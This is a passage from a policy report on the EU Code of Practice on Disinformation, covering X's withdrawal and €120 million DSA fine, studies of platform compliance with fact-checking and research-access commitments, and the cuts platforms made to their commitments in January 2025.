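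The Code allows companies to leave: "A Signatory may withdraw from the Code by notifying the Task-force." The company does not have to give reasons or advance notice, and the Code continues for the other signatories. Twitter left in 2023. Hermanns (2025) notes in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* that the clause remained after the Code was recognised under the DSA. A very large platform can therefore still leave, but it keeps its duties to assess and reduce risks under the DSA.

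### What changed in the 2025 text

The signatories amended the Code in October 2024 to prepare it for recognition. The overview published with the Code of Conduct on Disinformation describes the changes as technical, apart from minimal ones to the preamble. This is largely accurate for the 128 measures, which remained in place. Most of the edits update references to proposed laws that have since been adopted, including the AI Act and the 2024 regulation on political advertising. Some edits left outdated text around the new references. Measure 4.2, for example, now cites the political advertising regulation by number but still provides for negotiators failing to agree on a definition for it.

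The number of commitments fell from 44 to 43 because the signatories removed Commitment 44, in which very large platforms had promised to pay for independent audits of their compliance with the Code. The number of measures did not change because Commitment 44 had none. It had probably become redundant, since the annual DSA audits would cover the Code's commitments after recognition. The new preamble refers to the DSA audits directly.

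The two versions differ slightly, however. Commitment 44 required auditors to have proven expertise in disinformation, whereas the DSA requires expertise in risk management. Under the 2025 preamble, each company is also to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and these are expected to differ between companies. Two platforms could therefore accept the same measure but be audited against different benchmarks.

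Other new clauses deal with commitments that had since become law. The DSA now requires very large platforms to keep public archives of all their ads, so the preamble clarifies that they need not build a second archive for political ads under Commitment 10. The preamble treats researchers' access to data and the transparency of recommendation systems similarly. Where the Code and a law overlap, the law takes precedence and the Code can only add to it.

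The change with the greatest practical effect was probably a new right to drop individual commitments or measures. The 2022 preamble mentioned only adding commitments, although signatories could update their subscription documents after discussing the changes with the Task-force. The 2025 preamble expressly allows "unsubscribing" from commitments and measures that cease to be "relevant, pertinent and practicable". A signatory must explain its reasons and discuss a draft with the Task-force, but does not need the Task-force's approval. The word "practicable" widens the grounds for unsubscribing, since a measure can be relevant to a service and still be expensive or awkward to carry out.

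Signatories could also make such changes before recognition, and the Commission and the Board would then assess the Code using the revised subscription documents. The large platforms submitted theirs in January 2025, with far fewer commitments than they had accepted in 2022.

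## Twitter's withdrawal in 2023 and what followed

Twitter is the only major platform to have left the Code altogether. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it withdrew in late May 2023, and two months later he renamed it X.

### The first report and the withdrawal

When the Commission published the first reports under the 2022 Code in February 2023, it criticised Twitter's report by name. The report was short of data and contained nothing on the commitments to fact-checkers. That spring, Twitter closed the programme that gave academics access to its data, although the Code asks platforms to provide such access.

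After Twitter withdrew, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, reminded the company that the DSA would apply to large platforms after 25 August and that fighting disinformation would then be a legal obligation (Pingen, 2023, *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*). He described Articles 34 and 35 loosely, since they do not ban false statements, but he was right that the company could not opt out of the DSA. The Commission had designated Twitter as a very large platform on 25 April, a month before the company withdrew.

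The Commission was also dissatisfied with the companies that stayed. Before a meeting with the signatories on 5 June, Vice-President Jourová complained that their progress was too slow on pro-Kremlin propaganda and on independent access to data.

### What leaving changed

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok delivered their second reports in September 2023, the first to cover a full six months. X delivered none, so the public lost the Code's imperfect data on how many ads X had removed in each country and which fact-checkers it worked with. X also gave up its seat on the Task-force, which decides by consensus, and so lost the power to block new reporting requirements, though these would no longer apply to it. Auditors began examining signatories' commitments in July 2025, but the audits did not cover X because it no longer had any commitments under the Code.

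X was still bound by all its duties under the DSA, including risk assessments, annual audits, a public ad archive and data access for researchers. Outsiders could still study the platform, and in September 2023 the firm TrustLab found disinformation easier to discover on X than on the five other platforms it compared.

X missed its first legal deadline, for a risk assessment due on 28 August 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). On 5 September the Commission sent the company questions about risks to civic discourse and elections, and it received the assessment nine days later. In October it formally requested information on X's compliance with ten articles of the DSA. Under the Code, late or thin reports had led to little more than public criticism.

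### The case under the Digital Services Act

On 18 December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, the first under the DSA. *EU launches formal investigation into X content moderation*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission had begun a preliminary inquiry after false information, violent content and hate speech increased on the platform following the Hamas attacks of 7 October. Breton's announcement listed a suspected breach of the duty to counter disinformation.

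More specifically, the Commission said in a statement reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* that it would examine how well X's measures worked against "information manipulation", in particular Community Notes. This system lets volunteers add context to a post, and a note becomes visible to everyone once enough contributors who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The Code relies on professional fact-checkers instead, so the investigation raised the question of whether a company outside the Code could meet Article 35 with its own substitute.

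The Commission has not yet answered that question. It divided the case into four files and, on 12 July 2024, issued preliminary findings in three of them, covering X's blue checkmarks, its ad archive and researchers' access to data. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*, the investigation into illegal content and information manipulation continued. This was presumably the fourth file.

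The three parts of the case that advanced first were probably easier to prove. The Commission could test X's ad archive itself and interview researchers whose applications X had rejected. Deciding whether X's measures against manipulation satisfied Article 35 would require much more judgement.

### What the €120 million fine was for

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, two and a half years after the withdrawal. It was the first fine under the DSA. The Commission divided it among the three breaches, according to Agence Europe.

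| Breach | DSA article | Fine | What the Commission found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmarks | 25(1), deceptive design | €45 million | X sold "verified" status without meaningful identity checks, misleading users about which accounts were authentic |
| Researchers' access | 40(12) | €40 million | X rejected eligible researchers, delayed others and barred them in its terms from collecting public data themselves |
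| Ad archive | 39 | €35 million | The archive was hard to search and lacked key details, such as who had paid for an ad |

None of these articles is about disinformation or depends on a company's commitments under the Code. The Commission did not find that X had spread or tolerated too much false content, that Community Notes had failed, or that X had breached Articles 34 or 35.

The breaches for which the Commission fined X overlap with the Code, whose signatories make promises about impersonation, archives of political ads and data for researchers. The Commission cited fake accounts that had used the checkmark to defraud people, including one that posed as a travel company and targeted a customer seeking a refund. It also treated the obstruction of researchers as more serious because it made X's handling of systemic risks harder to supervise. Disinformation was therefore part of the background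 to the case, but the Commission did not have to prove any disinformation to impose the fine.

X disputed the checkmark finding on ten grounds. It argued, for example, that media coverage had made users aware of the checkmark's new meaning, and that the DSA does not require platforms to verify anyone. The Commission replied that the coverage was mostly in English, while X had more than 100 million users in the EU, which has 24 official languages. X also objected that the Commission had used statements from X's own risk assessments as evidence against it, which X said would encourage platforms to put less in them. The Commission rejected all ten arguments, but the objection about risk assessments has some merit, because supervision under the DSA depends heavily on companies describing their own risks candidly.

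The fine is about two-thirds of the 6% maximum, or 4% of X's annual revenue, which Agence Europe put at almost €3 billion. Agence Europe noted that the fine might seem small for a company with that revenue. It looks much smaller relative to the resources of all Musk's companies, which the Commission treated as a single economic entity when it considered how large a fine would deter X.

The public first saw the full decision in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a copy they had obtained by subpoena (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*). The Commission did not release it until May (MLex, 2026, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*). The Commission generally keeps the evidence in its DSA investigations confidential (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the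 DSA is Enforced*), so outsiders know little about what it has learned in the part of the case that concerns manipulation.

### The appeal and the 2026 decisions

Musk, X and its parent company, X.AI Holdings, challenged the fine at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official notice of the parent company's appeal, lists eight grounds. In three, the company argues that the Commission read Articles 25, 39 and 40(12) too broadly. In others, it disputes whether it can be liable for X's conduct, whether it had full access to the file and how the Commission calculated the fine. The court could therefore annul the fine, at least for this company, without ruling on how X treated users or researchers.

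In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. A spokesman replied that the Commission had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend the fine. The court has yet to rule.

X has agreed to change some of the practices for which the Commission fined it. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its ad archive, process researchers' applications faster, give researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting it automatically. The plan does not cover the checkmarks. A month earlier, the European Board for Digital Services had advised that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in its audit measures,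 according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. If X meets that deadline, researchers will get effective free access in early 2027, more than three and a half years after Twitter closed its academic programme.

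On 26 January 2026 the Commission expanded its investigation into systemic risks on X by opening a second case, about Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot. Users had asked Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The case concerns the duties in Articles 34 and 35, which the fine did not address, and the duty to report on them. The Commission also extended the 2023 case to cover X's recommendation systems more fully (Pingen 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*).

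Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had filed. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. X seems to have used the kind of discretion over what to assess that signatories have under the Code, although the Digital Services Act is binding and lets the Commission overrule X and fine it. Vergnolle considers the case a test of whether the Commission will use these powers, because child abuse images are clearly illegal, and she doubts that it could act firmly on disinformation if it failed in this case. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not decided the Grok case and appears to have made no finding on Community Notes either.

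### X and the hate speech code

X left the disinformation Code but still belongs to the Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online+, a revised version of a 2016 code. The Commission and the Board recognised the revised hate speech code in January 2025 under Article 45 of the DSA, which they also used for the disinformation Code a few weeks later. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) lists X among the hate speech code's 12 signatories. Auditors check X's commitments under that code every year, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark under Article 35.

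X has also taken part in monitoring under the hate speech code. In November and December 2025, outside organisations reported suspected hate speech to the platforms to test whether they reviewed at least half of the notices within 24 hours. Five services, including X, received relevant notices and met the target. X was the only one that did not dispute a large share of the cases or classify them as errors. It also submitted a report on its own performance, which it no longer does under the disinformation Code.

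X is therefore willing to accept a code with audits and legal weight. One possible reason it treats the two codes differently is that the hate speech code concerns speech that is already illegal, whereas most disinformation is lawful. Musk has repeatedly attacked EU rules on content moderation, so he may well object in principle to a code that covers lawful speech.

Cost could explain equally well why X belongs to the hate speech code but left the disinformation Code. The main test under the hate speech code lasts at most six weeks, and the DSA already requires X to process notices of illegal content. The disinformation Code requires far more reporting, as well as payments to fact-checkers. Because the disinformation Code is both more intrusive and more expensive, it is impossible to tell from X's membership of the hate speech code which objection mattered more.

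### Did leaving cost X anything?

X faced no penalty for withdrawing. The Code provides for none, and the €120 million fine concerned duties that would have applied even if X had remained a signatory. TikTok, which stayed in the Code, also faced preliminary findings that its ad archive broke the DSA. The Commission closed that matter without a fine on the day it fined X, because TikTok had made binding commitments to fix the archive. TikTok's willingness to settle probably explains the different outcomes better than its membership of the Code does.

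It is hard to say whether X's withdrawal from the Code drew the Commission's attention. X became the first company to face formal DSA proceedings less than seven months after it withdrew, and disinformation was one of the suspected breaches. But the Commission had other reasons to investigate, including the material that spread on X after 7 October, and might have done so even if X had stayed.

X also gave up a recognised way to show that it complies with the DSA, but this loss is easy to exaggerate. When the Commission and the Board recognised the Code in February 2025, an EU official stressed that signing it did not create a "presumption of innocence", according to Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation — but not X*. Signatories still had to take effective measures. X can defend Community Notes on their merits, although a recital in the DSA says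 the Commission may take into account an unexplained refusal to join a code.

Leaving the Code may have made X's position easier in one respect, because the Commission cannot accuse it of neglecting fact-checking commitments it no longer has. The Commission must show by other means that Community Notes do too little to reduce the risks. Whether X gained or lost more by leaving will depend largely on how the Commission decides that part of the case, which it opened three years ago.

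## How far platforms kept their voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2024

A platform could fall short of the 2022 Code in three ways. For example, a video service might agree to label false videos in Portugal and to report how many it labelled. If it leaves the space for the figure blank, it has failed to report. If it gives only a total for the whole EU, it has reported without usable data, because nobody can tell what it did in Portugal. If it labels hardly any videos, it has failed to act. A company can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others, for instance by reporting thoroughly on a programme that achieves little.

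Academics, fact-checkers and a firm hired by the platforms examined how the platforms performed in 2023 and 2024, before the Code had legal force. Most relied on the platforms' own reports, so they learned more about how the platforms reported than about what the platforms did.

### Missing answers and unusable figures

*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) was the first comprehensive check of whether platforms kept their commitments. Mündges and Park worked with a team of academics to code the 859 pages of reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. For each measure, the coders recorded whether any of the required text or figures were missing and scored the response as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Two people coded each section independently, and the lead authors settled their disagreements.

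| Company | Measures missing some text | Measures missing some figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The coders marked text as missing if a company left out even one relevant aspect, and marked figures as missing if the company had calculated them by an unsuitable method. The percentages therefore include both failures to report and reporting that contained no usable data.

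Twitter, which left the Code a few months later, plainly failed to report, since many sections of its report were empty. The other four companies often gave answers that were irrelevant or impossible to check:

- In the section on tools for media literacy, Instagram described a campaign that told young people about privacy settings and screen time.
- LinkedIn gave figures for only four of 12 listed manipulation tactics. To measure the use of fake followers, it counted the fake accounts that had followed someone, although a single fake account can follow hundreds of people.
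- TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067% of its monthly active users. Meta's estimate for its own platforms was about 5%, and Mündges and Park considered TikTok's figure implausibly low.

The companies scored worst on support for researchers, with an average of 1.6, and on fact-checking, with 1.7. They did best on political advertising, with 2.2, partly because Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of that chapter, saying they banned political ads. Mündges and Park did not test whether the bans worked, though they cite earlier research that found TikTok's enforcement insufficient. They assessed whether companies had met their reporting obligations, not whether the reports were accurate, so their scores cannot show whether a company failed to act.

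*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) reports on a similar exercise that Botan and Meyer led for the EU's digital media observatory, EDMO, covering January to June 2024. It was narrower, with eight commitments on media literacy, research and fact-checking, and seven services from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Two reviewers went through each service's report with a list of mostly yes-or-no questions and, where possible, checked its claims against outside sources. They rated compliance as low, partial or high.

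Only four of the 32 ratings were high. Google received two, for its cooperation with fact-checkers and its use of their work, and TikTok received two, for media literacy and access to data. A more detailed table in the same report, however, rates TikTok's media literacy work as partial. Meta received six partial ratings and two low ones. Microsoft was rated low on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer say this should be read in light of the particular risks of its services.

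"Compliance" here mainly meant that a report was complete and verifiable. Botan and Meyer assessed effectiveness separately, through a survey of 91 experts in 25 countries, and the results sometimes conflicted. TikTok earned its high rating on data access by documenting its research API, which lets researchers' software request data, and by publishing usage figures for each member state. However, a researcher who had used the API rated it "not useful" because the data did not match what researchers had collected directly from the site. This single answer is weak evidence about TikTok, but it illustrates how a well-documented programme can still disappoint its users.

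The survey's averages can also be ambiguous. Botan and Meyer rate the platforms' media literacy tools "very poor" overall, which they attribute to the many countries where respondents knew of no tools. Respondents who did know of tools from Google or Meta mostly rated them fair or good. The low average could therefore mean that platforms neglected some countries, or that respondents had not heard of their work there.

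News coverage tended to lose these distinctions. Most of Botan and Meyer's evidence supports the conclusion that the platforms had not shown what they were doing or whether it worked. Desmarais's *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* made the broader claim that they were not doing enough, which may be true.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) reviewed the next set of reports, covering July to December 2024, in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) and found another failure to report. Google had written only "not subscribed" under the fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube, although both were still signed up to most of those measures during that period. Google withdrew both services from the commitments in January 2025 and seems to have applied that decision to the previous half-year as well.

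Microsoft's reports on Bing became less informative after the network criticised them. In an earlier report, Microsoft had mentioned an agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times and treated a subscription to AFP's fact-checks as a fact-checking programme for most of Europe. The network objected that this was not real cooperation. In the new report, Microsoft mentioned agreements with "independent organizations" without naming them or giving any numbers, so outsiders could no longer check the claim.

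### What fact-checkers experienced

Fact-checkers know whether a platform has a contract with them and whether it tells them what happens to their work, so they can detect some failures to act that do not appear in platforms' reports. In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) compared their experience with the companies' accounts. She published the study in July 2026, a year after the Code gained legal force, but used platform reports from 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 and a survey from February 2025. Her results therefore describe the voluntary Code and cannot show whether legal recognition changed anything.

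The study draws on the same project as the EDMO report, including the same survey of fact-checkers, so the two are not independent evidence. Botan focused on Commitments 30 to 32, which cover fact-checking. The reviewers looked for details such as a list of partners, the financial support a company gave them and the number of posts it had acted on because of their work. They also recorded whether they could verify the figures independently.

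The survey covered 41 fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, most of them in senior posts such as editor-in-chief or head of a fact-checking unit. They rated the platforms on a five-point scale from very poor to excellent. Between them they had 50 agreements to assess: 18 with Facebook, 18 with Instagram, four each with Google Search, Bing and TikTok, two with YouTube and none with LinkedIn.

| | Meta | Google | Microsoft | TikTok |
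|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 36 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Fact-checkers' overall experience | Good/fair | Good/fair | Fair/poor | Poor |
| Quality of the cooperation | Good/fair | Good/fair | Poor | Very poor |
| Company's report: cooperation (Commitment 30) | Partial | Partial | Low | Partial |
| Company's report: use of fact-checks (31) | Partial | Partial | Low | Partial |
| Company's report: information for fact-checkers (32) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

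Of the four companies, TikTok received the best ratings for its reports but the worst from its fact-checking partners. It was the only one to score above "low" on Commitment 32, because it described a dashboard for fact-checkers and gave some figures about it. Its partners still complained that they did not know how their work affected TikTok's decisions.

Fact-checkers' main complaint about the other platforms was also a lack of feedback. They rarely learned whether a platform had labelled a post or shown it to fewer people because of their work. One said that the only data available was in the companies' own reports, "and we can't verify that it is accurate". Another called Meta's programme outstanding among the platforms but said that yearly contracts made it hard to keep a consistent team, which is difficult to reconcile with the Code's promise of "financially sustainable" cooperation.

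Botan concludes that the platforms' cooperation was "more performative than substantive". In her view, they worked with fact-checkers enough to appear compliant but gave them no real influence. She argues for mandatory rules on sharing data and measuring impact. Her evidence for the lack of feedback is strong because both the survey and the companies' reports show it. Her broader conclusion fits Meta less well, since Meta's partners rated it good or fair. Botan argues that those ratings should be re-evaluated because Meta has since withdrawn from fact-checking, mainly in the United States. That withdrawal is a good reason to worry about the European programme's future, but it does not show that the programme was symbolic in 2024.

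The sample is also small and uneven. Belgium and France each supplied between seven and nine of the 41 respondents, while several countries had only one. The ratings for Microsoft and TikTok are each based on just four agreements, so one or two different answers could have changed them. Botan does not claim that the survey is statistically representative. The survey was also under way when Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which may have affected how respondents felt about the company.

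Rating the companies' reports also involved a good deal of judgement. Botan and Meyer had rated Google "high" on Commitments 30 and 31, whereas Botan rated it "partial" for similar reasons. Her study also covered reports from early 2025, which might account for the lower rating. Reviewers also disagreed about what the reports contained. According to Botan, Meta mentioned 29 partner organisations without naming them or saying where they were based, but the EFCSN found that Facebook and Instagram both listed their 29 partners, which covered every member state except Malta.

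The disagreement over YouTube is more serious. The network judged that YouTube had made "no effort whatsoever" to integrate fact-checks into its service. YouTube had also once reported agreements with "EU-based" fact-checkers that covered countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. Botan and Meyer gave Google a single rating for both of its services, based largely on the company's own descriptions. Because Google Search did display fact-checks, the single rating may have hidden how little YouTube did.

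LinkedIn's own figures are the clearest sign of a failure to act. In its first report, LinkedIn said fact-checkers had reviewed 252 pieces of content. The number later fell to 146, then to 106 in the second half of 2024, when about 52 million people in the EU logged in to LinkedIn in an average month. A single organisation, Reuters, covered 21 languages. Outsiders know how little was checked only because LinkedIn reported a usable figure.

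### How many false posts carried a label

The structural indicators were supposed to measure what was actually on the platforms, which the research described so far did not examine. EDMO proposed six indicators in September 2022. By December, according to EDMO (2023), the signatories' working group had failed to agree, and the data that platforms had offered did not allow satisfactory comparisons between platforms. The group then used the platforms' money to hire TrustLab, a company that monitors disinformation, to measure two of the six: how common disinformation was and which accounts spread it.

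TrustLab's pilot appeared under the Code of Practice on Disinformation in September 2023 as *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation*. It covered six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Analysts in each country collected recent false claims from fact-checking sites and similar sources, and turned a random selection into search terms. They opened new accounts, searched for these terms on each platform and saved up to five posts per search. Trained moderators judged each of the 6,155 posts on how doubtful, checkable and harmful it was.

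The main result was for "discoverability", the share of search results that contained misinformation or disinformation. EDMO explains in *The first pilot measurement of structural indicators published* that TrustLab added this measure itself. The share was 43% on Twitter, 31% on Facebook, 24% on Instagram, 20% on TikTok, 9% on LinkedIn and 8% on YouTube. It varied widely between countries. On Facebook, it was 50% in Slovakia but 19% in Spain.

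TrustLab deliberately searched for subjects that attract falsehoods, so the 31% figure for Facebook does not apply to all posts on the platform. Mündges and Park criticised the pilot as too small and pointed out that people usually see posts in a personalised feed rather than by searching. TrustLab had proposed to study feeds as well, but the budget did not allow it. The pilot also could not detect any of the three failures, because it measured the problem and not the platforms' response, and a platform with many false posts might have been working hard to reduce them.

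TrustLab's second study under the Code, *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), came closer than its first to testing whether platforms acted. It recorded whether each post carried a warning label, a link to a fact-check or another visible sign of action by the platform. TrustLab collected 18,385 posts from five platforms in May and June 2024, around the European Parliament elections, and judged 3,985 of them, or 22%, to contain misinformation. Unlike the first study, this one left out X and included France as a fourth country.

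Very few of the false or misleading posts that TrustLab found showed any visible action by the platform. On Facebook, 15 of 1,917 had a fact-check link. Warning labels appeared on 19 of 467 posts on Instagram and 50 of 863 on TikTok. The TikTok labels that TrustLab lists were general notices, such as a link to information about Covid-19 vaccines, and did not tell users that the video was false. TrustLab's headline figure is that 95% of the misinformation posts had no visible action, but this matches the combined counts for TikTok and Instagram alone. The counts for all five platforms imply about 98%.

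This is the strongest evidence from the period that platforms failed to act, but it has important gaps:

- TrustLab could not count posts that the platforms had already removed, or see whether they had reduced a post's reach or cut off its advertising income.
- It checked each post only once, so it missed any labels that platforms added later.
- It did not open individual video pages on YouTube, and would have missed any fact-check panels there.

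The Code does not require platforms to label every false post. Commitment 31 lets them use fact-checks in other ways, and fact-checkers had probably never reviewed many of the posts in the sample. The study therefore shows that visible corrections were rare in search results on these subjects, but it does not prove that any platform broke a particular commitment.

TrustLab's second study also cannot show whether the situation improved after 2023. Facebook's discoverability was 31% in the first study and 44% in the second, but TrustLab had added a country, changed its search terms and collected the posts differently.

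### The platforms' own account

The platforms said they had done their utmost to meet the requests for data on the structural indicators, given the deadlines and legal constraints. In their reports for the second half of 2024, as summarised by the EFCSN, they gave some substantial figures for their fact-checking work.

Facebook reported that it had used 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million pieces of content in the EU. Instagram had used 43,000 articles to label over 2.2 million. Users who tried to share content that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading saw a warning, and they abandoned 47% of those attempts on Facebook and 46% on Instagram. On TikTok, about 32% of users did not share a video after a warning that its content was unverified, up from about 30% in the previous six months.

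Google had earlier reported that users in the EU saw fact-checks in its search results more than 120 million times every six months. It also cited its funding, including €25 million over five years for the European Media and Information Fund. Mündges and Park noted that fact-checking is only one of the fund's four areas, and that Google did not say how much of its support went to fact-checkers in the EU.

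Meta's figures in particular are strong evidence that the companies took some action. The network, which often criticises the platforms, considered Meta's programme the best in many respects, though it objected that fact-checkers could not check politicians. But the figures do not show how much difference the labels made, because some people would have changed their minds about sharing a post without a warning, and the reported percentages include no comparison with similar users who did not see one.

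Facebook's 27 million labels can also be consistent with TrustLab's finding that 99% of the false posts it identified there had no fact-check link. Without the baseline figures that the signatories had promised, neither Facebook nor its critics can show what share of the misinformation the labels covered.

### Who carried out the studies

Most of the critics had a stake in the subject. EFCSN members could gain contracts and income if platforms kept their promises, and the EFCSN repeatedly calls for fair payment in its report. Park and Botan belong to EDMO, which includes fact-checkers and receives EU funding. EDMO also invited the experts who answered its survey. These connections may have made the critics more likely to treat professional fact-checking as the right response to disinformation, and less attentive to alternatives such as Community Notes.

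These interests probably do not explain the main findings. Anyone can check whether a company left a section blank or gave figures for only four of 12 tactics. The network also praised Meta and some of TikTok's work, and criticised TikTok for removing videos when it could have labelled them. Some fact-checkers might have had a reason to be lenient, since 36 of the 50 agreements in Botan's survey were with Meta, which pays for their work. TrustLab also had a reason to be lenient, because the platforms it measured were its customers. TrustLab states that it chose its methods and analysed the results without the platforms' input, and it still found that they had left almost all the misinformation in its sample without a visible label.

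## The commitments platforms dropped before the Code gained legal force, January 2025

In January 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed new subscription documents setting out which commitments they would accept once the Code had legal force. Across their 11 services, they dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022.

### How the companies came to file again

The Commission began preparing the Code for recognition in May 2024. Its emails to the signatories appear in the House Judiciary Committee's *Disinformation Code Exhibits* (2026), a collection of documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies. The Commission called an extraordinary online meeting for 22 May, sent draft additions to the preamble the next day and asked signatories to return a signed "submission form" by 10 June. TikTok asked for a separate conversation to check that it had understood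 the proposal. On 6 June the Commission told signatories that they did not need to send the forms for the moment. It gave no reason and invited them to a third meeting on the latest developments.

In October 2024 the signatories adopted the amended text and submitted it for recognition. The European Commission says that it and the Board later endorsed the Code "at the request of the signatories". This is formally correct, but the Commission had called the meetings, proposed the new wording and set the first deadline. *Google won't add fact checks despite new EU law* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Commission had spent the previous year privately urging technology companies to accept the conversion.

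The last steps coincided with a change of government in the United States. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme. Google signed its new subscription document on 15 January and wrote to the Commission about fact-checking the next day. The Commission published all the companies' documents on 22 January, two days after Donald Trump's inauguration.

### How much they dropped

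Democracy Reporting International compared the new documents with those from 2022. For each service, it counted how many of the 132 available items the company had accepted.

| Service | Accepted in 2022 | Accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
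| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |
| **All services** | **845** | **581** | **−31%** |

These figures come from the group's brief of 7 February. An earlier set of slides, Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments*, gives slightly different totals, including 48 for LinkedIn and 34 for Bing in 2025. The slides also list 23 monitoring measures for Google Advertising in 2022, although the monitoring chapter has only 13. The brief's figures are more reliable, and counting the items in Google's own document gives the same totals for its three services.

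The 31% figure probably understates the retreat, because it includes promises about running the Code, such as updating the shared website and attending meetings, most of which the companies kept. In the six chapters that deal with disinformation, the number of accepted measures fell 44%, from 490 to 273. Of the 155 items counted as accepted by Google's three services in 2025, 99 concerned the website, the Task-force and reporting. These were 33 items that Google had accepted once for the whole company, counted once for each service.

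The cuts were deepest in fact-checking, where measures fell from 73 to 26. Measures on political advertising fell from 105 to 47, and those on support for researchers from 82 to 39. The chapter on fake accounts and other manipulation shrank only slightly, from 47 measures to 42.

Some of the dropped measures mattered much less than others. Google Advertising and TikTok each gave up 24 measures on political ads, which TikTok already banned and Google planned to stop selling in the EU. Excluding those 48 measures, the overall reduction would be 27%.

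### Google

In its subscription document, Google (2025) withdrew Search and YouTube from the whole fact-checking chapter. It gave the same explanation for Commitments 30, 31 and 32, saying they were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for the two services to reduce the risk of disinformation. It added that both services already had "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and offered users other ways to judge whether information was accurate.

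The first phrase comes from the Code's amended preamble and the second from Article 35 of the DSA. Google was therefore declaring that it already met its legal duty, but it offered no evidence for this in the document. It was up to auditors and the Commission to judge whether Google complied.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave a fuller explanation in his letter to Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission technology official, which Axios obtained. Walker wrote that adding fact-checks "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services", and that Google would leave all the fact-checking commitments before the Code became a code of conduct. He said Google's existing approach had worked during the many elections of 2024, and that he had already told the Commission Google did not plan to comply.

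Axios overstated the Code's obligations when it reported that Google would have to show fact-checks beside search results and videos and build them into its ranking systems. Commitment 31 also lets a platform use fact-checks in other ways, and Google was free to decline the commitment, as it did.

Walker's claim that fact-checks do not suit Google's services is more convincing for YouTube than for Search. Google had never used fact-checks in content moderation, according to Axios, and European fact-checkers had found no effort to integrate them into YouTube. Search, however, does display other organisations' fact-checks. This is apparently quite rare, according to heise online's *Google does not want to introduce its own fact checks*, but Google had cited the number of views in its reports under the Code. For Search, Google therefore withdrew a promise about something it was already doing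 and had presented as an achievement.

The alternatives Walker described would replace only part of what fact-checkers do. Google's SynthID watermark and its labels for AI-generated videos tell users how something was made, but they would not help someone who sees a genuine photograph of a flood with a false date. A newer YouTube feature, which lets some users add notes to videos, is closer to fact-checking, but Walker claimed only that it had "significant potential". Google also writes in its subscription document that it promotes authoritative sources and removes some harmful misinformation from YouTube, but the document contains no figures for comparing these alternatives with fact-checking.

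News coverage focused on fact-checking, but Google also withdrew from three measures on advertising. Two were under Commitment 1, on cutting off the money that disinformation earns, and one under Commitment 2, on ads that spread it. Google said it remained "overall committed" to both, but that the wording of the three measures "could require" it to do things that were not reasonable or proportionate. It did not say which wording it meant.

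Google attached conditions to some of the measures it kept. For Search and YouTube, it accepted three measures on manipulative behaviour on the understanding that "approximate reporting based on readily available data is acceptable". This condition would make it harder for an auditor to fault Google for imprecise figures.

For Measure 18.1, on designing services so that false information does not go viral, Google argued that it already assesses and reduces such risks under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. The DSA does cover the design of recommendation systems, but Democracy Reporting International points out that Measure 18.1 also included publishing the main parameters of those systems. Google kept Commitment 19, on explaining the same parameters to users, so the practical loss may be small.

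### Microsoft

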